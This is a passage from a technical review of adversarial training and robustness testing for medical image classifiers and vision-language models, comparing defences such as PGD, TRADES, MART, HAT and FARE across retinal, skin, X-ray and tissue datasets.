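MART's steady scores on the retinal photographs may come from giving nearly every photograph the same answer. *CANet* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2019) lists 546 of Messidor's 1,200 photographs as grade 0 (no retinopathy). If grades 1 to 3 count as diseased, a model that always answers "diseased" is right 54.5% of the time, or on about 131 of 240 photographs. MART was right on 132 clean photographs and on 131 at both 1/255 and 2/255.

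The match is suspicious, but AutoAttack at 8/255 cut MART's correct answers to 118, so the model didn't give every image the same label. The most likely explanation is that it called most patients diseased and separated the rest poorly.

The constant answer also scores higher than all five other defences at 4/255 and 8/255, and at 2/255 the best of them is ahead by only 1.3 points. The test photographs were a random sample, so the constant answer's actual score could be about three points higher or lower. Some studies count Messidor grades 0 and 1 together as healthy. Always answering "healthy" would then score about 58%, and MART would score lower than that even without an attack.

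Part of the problem is that the undefended models were weak. In *Learned Pre-Processing for Automatic Diabetic Retinopathy Detection on Eye Fundus Images* (2020), an Inception V3 network reached 89.5% on 238 Messidor photographs, with grade 0 labelled healthy and the other grades unhealthy. Dong and colleagues' undefended ResNet reached 71.3%. A stronger starting model would give the defended models more room to score above a classifier that always gives the same answer.

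On the four-class retinal task, the best result at 8/255 (43.9%, from HAT on a large network) is below the 45.5% scored by a model that always predicts "grade 0".

*Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection* (2017) reports that 471 of the 750 skin images outside the training set are ordinary moles. A classifier that always answered "mole" on the three-class task would score 62.8%, higher than every ResNet-18 model in the benchmark, including the undefended one at 60.0%.

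A model that scores below the constant answer may still have learned something. If its training gave extra weight to rare diagnoses, it might detect many melanomas but also call some harmless moles dangerous, which could be a sensible choice. Plain accuracy can't distinguish such a model from a useless one. Balanced accuracy would help, since any constant answer scores 50% with two classes, 33% with three and 25% with four.

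### Why the order changes between networks

Dong and colleagues repeated the multi-class tests on two more networks, the small MobileNetV2 and the much larger Wide-ResNet-28-10. Each table cell gives the percentage accuracy on clean images, then under AutoAttack at 8/255. The retinal task has four classes and the skin task has three.

| Training | Retina, MobileNetV2 | Retina, ResNet-18 | Retina, Wide-ResNet | Skin, MobileNetV2 | Skin, ResNet-18 | Skin, Wide-ResNet |
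|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.9 / 24.2 | 46.7 / 28.3 | 57.9 / 41.5 | 50.6 / 23.2 | 52.0 / 20.9 | 62.4 / 31.8 |
| TRADES | 43.6 / 25.0 | 44.6 / 12.5 | 58.5 / 42.8 | 51.3 / 23.7 | 52.9 / 12.7 | 63.1 / 32.3 |
| MART | 40.8 / 26.8 | 42.5 / 36.7 | 56.6 / 40.3 | 49.2 / 25.3 | 49.6 / 14.0 | 61.8 / 33.8 |
| MPAdvT | 45.6 / 27.0 | 47.3 / 29.8 | 59.2 / 43.7 | 52.8 / 25.5 | 52.8 / 22.5 | 63.7 / 34.0 |
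| HAT | 46.1 / 27.5 | 46.7 / 1.7 | 61.2 / 43.9 | 53.7 / 27.3 | 57.1 / 12.5 | 65.2 / 34.7 |

Under attack, HAT performs worst on ResNet-18 in both tasks and best on both other networks. TRADES performs much worse than PGD training on ResNet-18 and slightly better everywhere else.

Dong and colleagues suggest that PGD training and MART did better than TRADES and HAT on ResNet-18 because the two pairs make their altered images differently. PGD training and MART use the true diagnosis to choose how to alter each image, and TRADES doesn't. This explanation is plausible, but the same difference exists on the other networks, where the advantage disappears.

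They also conclude that larger networks are more robust. This is true of Wide-ResNet compared with MobileNetV2, but ResNet-18 doesn't fit the pattern. It is larger than MobileNetV2, yet on the retinal task HAT kept 1.7% accuracy on ResNet-18 and 27.5% on MobileNetV2.

The quality of HAT's helper labels can't explain the gap either. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) groups HAT with methods that use an ordinarily trained network's output to correct the defended one, so a poor ordinary network could give the defended one bad labels. But ordinary training gave almost the same clean accuracy on MobileNetV2 (48.5%) as on ResNet-18 (50.0%).

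The most likely explanation is that the researchers trained the ResNet-18 models with different settings, such as another penalty weight or stopping point. The scores contain a hint of this. A single test run on 240 photographs can give 41.3% or 41.7% but nothing in between. Most of the ResNet-18 scores are ones a single run could give, but most of the defended Wide-ResNet scores, including the 41.5% for PGD training, are not. These Wide-ResNet scores may be averages over several runs, which would make them more reliable than the ResNet-18 scores but not directly comparable with them.

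The choice of defence matters little on Wide-ResNet. The five methods are within 3.6 points of each other on the retinal task under attack, a difference of about nine photographs, and HAT leads MPAdvT by the equivalent of half a photograph. The choice of network matters much more, since moving from ResNet-18 to Wide-ResNet improved the result of PGD training alone by 13 points.

MPAdvT had a small but unusually consistent advantage over PGD training under AutoAttack. It was ahead at every budget on both ResNet-18 retinal tasks and both skin tasks, by 0.1 to 1.7 points, and on the other two networks by 2.2 to 2.8. These tests reuse the same few trained models, so they are weaker evidence than tests on separately trained models would be. PGD training was slightly ahead on chest X-rays. Varying the attack during training seems to do no harm on the retinal and skin photographs, and it may help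 a little.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

No independent study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the ARFL or MIRST experiments, or compared either method with other defences. Mouton and colleagues used TRADES in 2026 to study robust features, not to find the best defence.

The closest recent comparison is by Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, who tested ordinary, PGD and mixed training alongside four methods based on data augmentation. Their own method, RTDA (robust training with data augmentation), trains on PGD-altered images with the correct labels and penalises disagreement between the predictions for a clean image, its altered version and a randomly augmented copy. This penalty resembles the one in TRADES, which they did not test.

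The order again depended on the dataset. On chest X-rays, PGD training was the most robust at larger budgets, 3 to 5 points ahead of RTDA. It was also the most robust on lung ultrasound, though it lost some clean accuracy. At the largest budget tested on ultrasound, RTDA stayed above 70%, while RobustAugMix, an earlier method with a similar penalty, fell to about 30%. On mammograms, RTDA was the most robust up to a Euclidean budget of 8, and PGD training was no more than 5 points better than ordinary training at most budgets.

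PGD training also had little benefit on mammograms in the ARFL experiments. In both studies, though, the training and test budgets differed greatly. Hao and colleagues trained at a hundred times their test budget, while Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained at 0.15 and tested at budgets up to and above 8. Neither result shows how well PGD training works on mammograms when the two budgets match.

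Martínez-Martínez and colleagues chose the learning rate and similar settings for the ordinary model, then used the same ones for every defence. This treats the defences equally, but the settings may suit some better than others. Mixed training overfitted on the ultrasound images, and they left it out of those results. With a different learning rate or early stopping, mixed training might have been competitive.

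A fairer test of ARFL, TRADES and MIRST would be fairly easy to run, because the CMMD mammograms and the ARFL code are both public. It would try the same number of settings for each method, choose among them using validation images, and run MIRST with and without drop-max in a network that can adapt to it. Testing the finished models at perturbation limits from 0.0001 to 5/255, the limit used in the ultrasound study, would show where their ranking changes.

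## Protection against other attacks and image changes, and in large pretrained models

Nearly all the tests so far limit how much an attacker can change each pixel. A real attacker can exceed that limit, and so can ordinary blur in a scan. Large models would take too much computing power to train adversarially from scratch, so defenders can only adjust models that have already been pretrained.

### Changes outside the per-pixel budget

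Adversarial training uses only images whose changes stay within the budget, so it doesn't train the network to classify images with larger changes correctly. Even harmless changes can be far larger than the budget. A budget of 4/255 lets each pixel change by up to 4 grey levels, but shifting an X-ray sideways by one pixel may change a pixel at the edge of a rib by 80, and brightening the image by a tenth changes a pixel at level 150 by 15. A network trained with this budget may still classify both images correctly.

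In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured how much protection carries over to new attacks. They trained 50-layer ResNets on 100 classes of everyday photographs, then tested them against six attacks not used in training, including warping, artificial fog and snow, and changes to the JPEG encoding. They scored each network against each attack, with 100 meaning that it did as well as the best networks trained against that attack.

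| Training budget, grey levels | Clean accuracy, % | Score, per-pixel attack | Average score, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Adversarial training gives some protection against other attacks and image changes, but this protection peaks at a budget of 4 to 8 levels. Larger budgets make the network more resistant to per-pixel attacks but less resistant to everything else. Training with a Euclidean budget did somewhat better, with an average score of up to 50.7.

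Some attacks exploit the way medical images are made. An ultrasound machine reconstructs its image from radio-frequency signals. In *Adversarial attacks on deep learning models for fatty liver disease classification*, Byra, Styczynski and colleagues (2020) altered this reconstruction step instead of the finished pixels, and fooled a fatty liver classifier 48% of the time.

### Redrawing an X-ray with a diffusion model

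In August 2026, *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* described an attack that doesn't limit how much each pixel can change. It adds noise to a compressed version of the X-ray, and a diffusion model then removes the noise, guided by the prompt "chest X-ray image of t pathology", where "t" is a made-up word whose meaning the attack adjusts. The attack needs white-box access because it passes the classifier's gradient back through the diffusion model to the text encoder. This trains the encoder to guide the diffusion model toward X-rays that the classifier gets wrong.

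The table gives the AUC in per cent for three undefended networks.

| Task | Network | No attack | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial lung collapse | DenseNet | 79.3 | 45.3 | 45.0 | 38.9 |
| Partial lung collapse | ResNet | 75.6 | 74.5 | 68.9 | 56.5 |
| Partial lung collapse | EfficientNet | 67.8 | 66.3 | 53.4 | 40.3 |
| 15 labels | DenseNet | 83.2 | 56.4 | 53.7 | 48.8 |
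| 15 labels | ResNet | 78.1 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 45.3 |
| 15 labels | EfficientNet | 79.9 | 49.6 | 50.8 | 44.4 |

The diffusion attack did the most damage every time, but the other attacks it was compared with were weak. PGD lowered the ResNet's AUC for lung collapse by only 1.1 points, and one-step FGSM did more damage, which suggests that PGD was badly set up. By contrast, Dong and colleagues' PGD attack cut the AUC of a chest X-ray model by 48 points with a change of one grey level.

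A clinician compared the generated images with the originals. The diagnosis stayed the same for 95.9% of the lung-collapse images but only 73.8% of those from the 15-label task. The attack may therefore have changed what the X-ray showed in about a quarter of the 15-label images, and a classifier that changed its answer on those wasn't necessarily wrong. One clinician's judgement is also weak evidence.

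Pal and colleagues, who developed the attack, then retrained a classifier with generated images added to its training set under their original labels. With 75% adversarial images, the AUC under the diffusion attack rose from 44.4% to 53.6%, compared with 79.9% for the original model on clean images. The AUC under attack was 46.5% with JPEG compression and 45.8% with smoothing. If the clinician's judgements are right, many of the added images had doubtful labels, which could have limited the retrained model's performance. This retraining differs from PGD adversarial training, which makes new altered images for every batch. The study tested no PGD-trained model, so it doesn't show whether PGD training helps against redrawn X-rays.

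### Black-box and transferred attacks on defended models

Dong and colleagues also attacked their defended models without using the weights, with Square Attack and PGD images transferred from a MobileNetV2. The table shows the percentage accuracy of ResNet-18 on the four-class retinal task with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Training | No attack | AutoAttack | Square Attack | Transferred PGD |
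|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.7 |
| PGD | 46.7 | 28.3 | 29.2 | 44.6 |
| TRADES | 44.6 | 12.5 | 16.3 | 36.3 |
| MART | 42.5 | 36.7 | 40.4 | 42.5 |
| HAT | 46.7 | 1.7 | 6.3 | 40.8 |

The PGD-trained model lost only 2.1 points on adversarial images transferred from another model. On the two-class skin task, it lost 3.1 points on transferred images and 21.2 under Square Attack, which queries the model. Adversarial training therefore protects well against an attacker who can neither see nor query the model.

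Accuracy on transferred images is weak evidence of robustness. HAT kept 40.8% accuracy on these images, almost as much as PGD training, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 1.7%. Harmful changes existed for nearly every photograph, and the attack made with the substitute network missed many of them. An attacker with a better substitute, perhaps one also trained adversarially, might find more.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a realistic test should at least let the attacker query the model and know its architecture and training method. Many defences fail even this test. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that seven of nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25% against black-box attacks adapted to the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends black-box and transferred attacks as an additional check. This is the right role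 for them, since they can expose gradient masking but can't show that a stronger attack would fail.

### Average failure or the worst case

Some researchers think that the worst case is the wrong thing to measure in a clinic. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, propose measuring the probability that a diagnosis stays correct when the image changes at random:

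PR(x) = probability that the model classifies x + δ correctly

where δ is a random change drawn from a chosen distribution. If one change in a million reverses the diagnosis, PR is 99.9999%, but a worst-case test counts the image as a failure. Hospitals already accept small risks from other equipment, so a low failure rate may be a more practical goal than no failures at all.

Two ordinarily trained networks were tested on PathMNIST, a set of colorectal tissue images. ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 90.68%. The table gives PR in per cent for several kinds of image damage.

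| Network | Defocus | Motion blur | Saturation | Brighter | Darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 66.0 | 40.2 | 77.0 | 62.8 | 76.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 72.3 | 40.7 | 76.9 | 67.9 | 77.0 |

These figures probably overstate the networks' accuracy, because the test followed a protocol that counts only images the network classifies correctly when undamaged. Under motion blur, ResNet-18 would then classify about 36% of all images correctly (40.2% of 90.68%). The results also depend on how much blur the software adds, so they don't measure failure rates at any particular clinic. The study tested no adversarially trained networks, but Mouton and colleagues found that TRADES nearly doubled accuracy on corrupted versions of the same kind of images.

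Security researchers reply that attackers don't choose changes at random. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on CIFAR-10 photographs using both measures. In the table, PR again covers only images that the network classified correctly without noise, and all figures are percentages.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | PR, noise up to 0.03 | PR, noise up to 0.12 |
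|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.0 | 97.64 | 47.07 |
| Random uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.0 | 99.12 | 70.48 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 94.85 |
| TRADES | 83.34 | 48.99 | 99.55 | 94.55 |

A network trained on random noise keeps more than 99% of its correct answers under mild noise but none under AutoAttack, so a high PR is not evidence of security.

The benchmark's developers also suggest that adversarial training improves average robustness "for free", so separate methods may be unnecessary. This overstates the benefit, because PR excludes images that the adversarially trained model misclassifies before any noise is added. Multiplying PR by clean accuracy gives the share of all images classified correctly under noise. With noise up to 0.03, this share is about 93% for noise training and 84% for PGD training. At 0.12 (about 31 grey levels), PGD training does better, with 80%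 against 66%, but training on Gaussian noise also reaches 80% and keeps a clean accuracy of 93.3%. Adversarial training is therefore a poor choice for a hospital concerned only about noise.

Realistic image changes can do more harm when an attacker chooses them. Kang and colleagues found that light snowfall placed by an attacker caused more errors than heavy random snow. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) reports that design choices that seemed to help small medical networks with realistic damage did not, by themselves, make them robust to white-box attacks. A hospital therefore needs to measure separately how often ordinary damage causes errors and what an attacker could do.

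### Adversarial training with data augmentation

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tried to improve both at once with RTDA, which adds data augmentation to PGD training. Its loss is

L(x + δ, y) + λ × JSD(clean, augmented, altered)

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much several predictions disagree. It is the average KL divergence of the predictions from their mean. Suppose an ill patient's scan gets a 0.9 probability of "ill" when clean, 0.8 when augmented and 0.4 when attacked. The mean is 0.7, and the divergence is 0.11. With λ at 1, the total loss is 0.92 + 0.11 = 1.03.

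RobustAugMix uses the same penalty but computes its main loss on the clean image. In the example, its total loss would be only 0.11 + 0.11 = 0.22, so training would push the model much less to correct its answer on the attacked image. This may explain why RobustAugMix was much less robust than RTDA on ultrasound.

The experiments used 6,432 chest X-rays, 9,173 mammograms and 3,119 frames from 195 lung ultrasound videos, with five models per method. PGD took seven steps in training and 20 in testing. To imitate a change of scanner or technique, the researchers raised the contrast of the test images. For ultrasound they also lowered it, as can happen when someone presses the probe too hard. They measured the result with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the truth. Predicting 0.8 for an ill patient gives a score of 0.04, and lower scores are better.

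On X-rays, only RTDA combined a low Brier score on both normal and high-contrast images with good resistance to attacks. On high-contrast mammograms, the only method that did better than RTDA was training on contrast changes without attacks. On ultrasound, RTDA lost some accuracy on clean images, and RobustAugMix and AugMix (the same kind of augmentation without attacks) were more robust to the contrast changes.

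The contrast test favoured the augmentation methods, including RTDA, because their training images had the same kind of contrast change, unlike those used in ordinary and PGD training. Images from a different hospital would be a fairer test. The ultrasound scores may also be too high if frames from one video ended up in both the training and test sets, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

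### Adversarial fine-tuning of vision-language models

A vision-language model learns from images paired with text. CLIP, the best-known design, has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn an X-ray and a phrase such as "pneumonia" into lists of numbers called embeddings. The model chooses the phrase whose embedding points in the direction closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model can assess a disease without training on labelled examples of it. An attacker alters the image so that its embedding moves towards the embedding of a wrong phrase.

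Adversarial fine-tuning continues training the image encoder on attacked images and leaves the text encoder unchanged. Three methods differ in the objective they use to train the image encoder.

- TeCoA uses ordinary PGD adversarial training, with the similarities between the image and a fixed list of phrases as the scores.
- PMG-FT (its inventors call it PMG-AFT) adds a penalty that keeps the model's output close to that of the original. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) likens the original model to a teacher guiding a student.
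- FARE uses neither labels nor phrases. It makes the attacked image's embedding match the one that the original encoder φ₀ gives the clean image.

FARE's loss for an image is

max over δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²

where φ is the encoder in training. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced it because TeCoA can distort the embeddings for any phrase outside its list. They prove that small movements of the embedding also change its similarity to any phrase only slightly. If the original embedding has length 10 and moves by 0.5, the similarity changes by at most 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1. A hospital could apply FARE to undiagnosed scans, but it would also preserve the original model's mistakes.

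Dong and colleagues compared the three on a CLIP model pretrained on radiology images. They fine-tuned it on MIMIC, a collection of chest X-rays with written reports, and tested it on three other collections. The table gives zero-shot AUC in per cent, first on clean images and then under 20-step PGD.

| Method | ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 67.4 / 52.6 | 85.7 / 68.5 | 60.2 / 48.3 |
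| PMG-FT | 69.2 / 53.8 | 85.0 / 68.8 | 61.9 / 49.5 |
| FARE | 70.2 / 54.1 | 86.6 / 69.4 | 62.7 / 50.5 |

FARE scored highest in every column, by 0.3 to 2.8 points. Its advantage comes mostly from clean images, since the attack lowered its score about as much as the others'. On CheXpert, the drop was 17.2 points for both FARE and TeCoA and 16.2 for PMG-FT. Dong and colleagues conclude that the robustness generalises well to new datasets. That holds for CheXpert at most, because under attack the models were close to guessing on the other two. PadChest is especially hard, with 192 diseases, many of them rare. The comparison also omits the original model, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning lowered scores on clean images or raised them under attack.

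Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA, a model that answers questions about everyday images, with the original CLIP encoder and with two defended encoders, FARE and TeCoA. Its average score on clean images was 76.2 with the original encoder, 71.1 with FARE and 61.6 with TeCoA. An attack at 4/255 cut these scores to 1.0, 20.1 and 19.0. The defended encoders had been trained at 2/255, and this extra training took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

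FARE's lead may not hold against other methods or on other data. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) presents a method for everyday images whose accuracy is 3.41 points lower than FARE's on clean images but 23.84 points higher under attack. Robustness gained through fine-tuning can also transfer poorly to images unlike the fine-tuning data. According to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), fine-tuning with PMG-AFT on ImageNet raised accuracy under a 1/255 attack from 1.1% to 39.4% on ImageNet itself, but only from 0.1% to 3.0% on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs of some of the same classes. A hospital should therefore test a fine-tuned model on its own scans.

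### Distillation into a smaller network

Adversarial distillation transfers what a large model (the teacher) has learned to a smaller one (the student) while making the student robust. Most earlier methods need a teacher that is already robust, but *DGHFA* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, MICCAI 2025) does not. It distills two medical vision-language models, Conch for tissue images and CXR-CLIP for chest X-rays, into a ResNet-18.

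The student trains on clean and PGD-altered images with the true labels, and learns to match the teacher's predictions. Of the two new loss terms, the first makes the student's loss gradients resemble the teacher's, with extra weight on images the teacher is unsure about and on classes that are easy to attack. The second keeps the student's features for a clean image close to those for copies altered at several strengths. MIRST also trains on copies of several strengths, but this method shifts weight towards the strongest copies as training goes on.

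The gradient term can't be computed as printed, because it subtracts one encoder's weight gradients from the other's, and the two encoders have different numbers of weights. The code may instead compare gradients with respect to the pixels, which both networks share.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, on clean images and then under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Model | Tissue (CRC100K) | Chest X-rays (RSNA) |
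|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 92.7 / 44.5 | 78.2 / 29.5 |
| ResNet-18, PGD training | 75.8 / 62.7 | 70.2 / 46.7 |
| AdaAD (earlier distillation method) | 93.2 / 84.5 | 83.2 / 66.9 |
| DGHFA | 95.8 / 86.3 | 85.4 / 68.4 |
| Teacher, fine-tuned | 97.3 / 63.6 | 89.5 / 54.5 |

If these figures are right, the student is far more robust than its teacher and beats ordinary training even on clean images. But the attack looks too weak. The undefended ResNet-18 kept 44.5% accuracy on tissue images at 8/255, whereas Mouton and colleagues' undefended networks misclassified almost every such image at 4/255. The standard AutoAttack also doesn't work on the two-class X-ray task. The ranking may hold under a stronger attack, but the student's worst-case accuracy is probably well below 86.3%.

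### Medical foundation models in 2026

Most of the 2026 results on medical foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks, concern ordinary image changes rather than attacks. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tests seven models with 40 kinds of image damage. In models that outline organs and lesions, the fine-tuning method mattered most. Models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, lost nearly twice as much performance as models fine-tuned by training every weight. When answering questions about images, medical models lost less than 20%, while the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 54%.

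Fine-tuning can also reduce a model's dependence on where an image came from. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), Phikon-v2 initially grouped tissue images by medical centre and not at all by whether they showed cancer spread. After fine-tuning, it grouped them mainly by biology. This should help the model at a new hospital, but it doesn't show that the model resists PGD attacks.

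Attackers no longer need access to these models' weights. *When Background Matters* (2026) describes altered medical images that transfer to closed models, including Gemini and GPT-5, and still work after defences that add noise to the image or try to clean it. Some developers have begun to use adversarial training in medical vision-language models. *Aloe-Vision* (2026) adds a fine-tuning stage on adversarial examples from a single source to test whether the robustness extends to other specialties and types of scan. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) fine-tunes on a mixture of clean and attacked images, much like mixed adversarial training, and compares the result with a version fine-tuned only on clean images.
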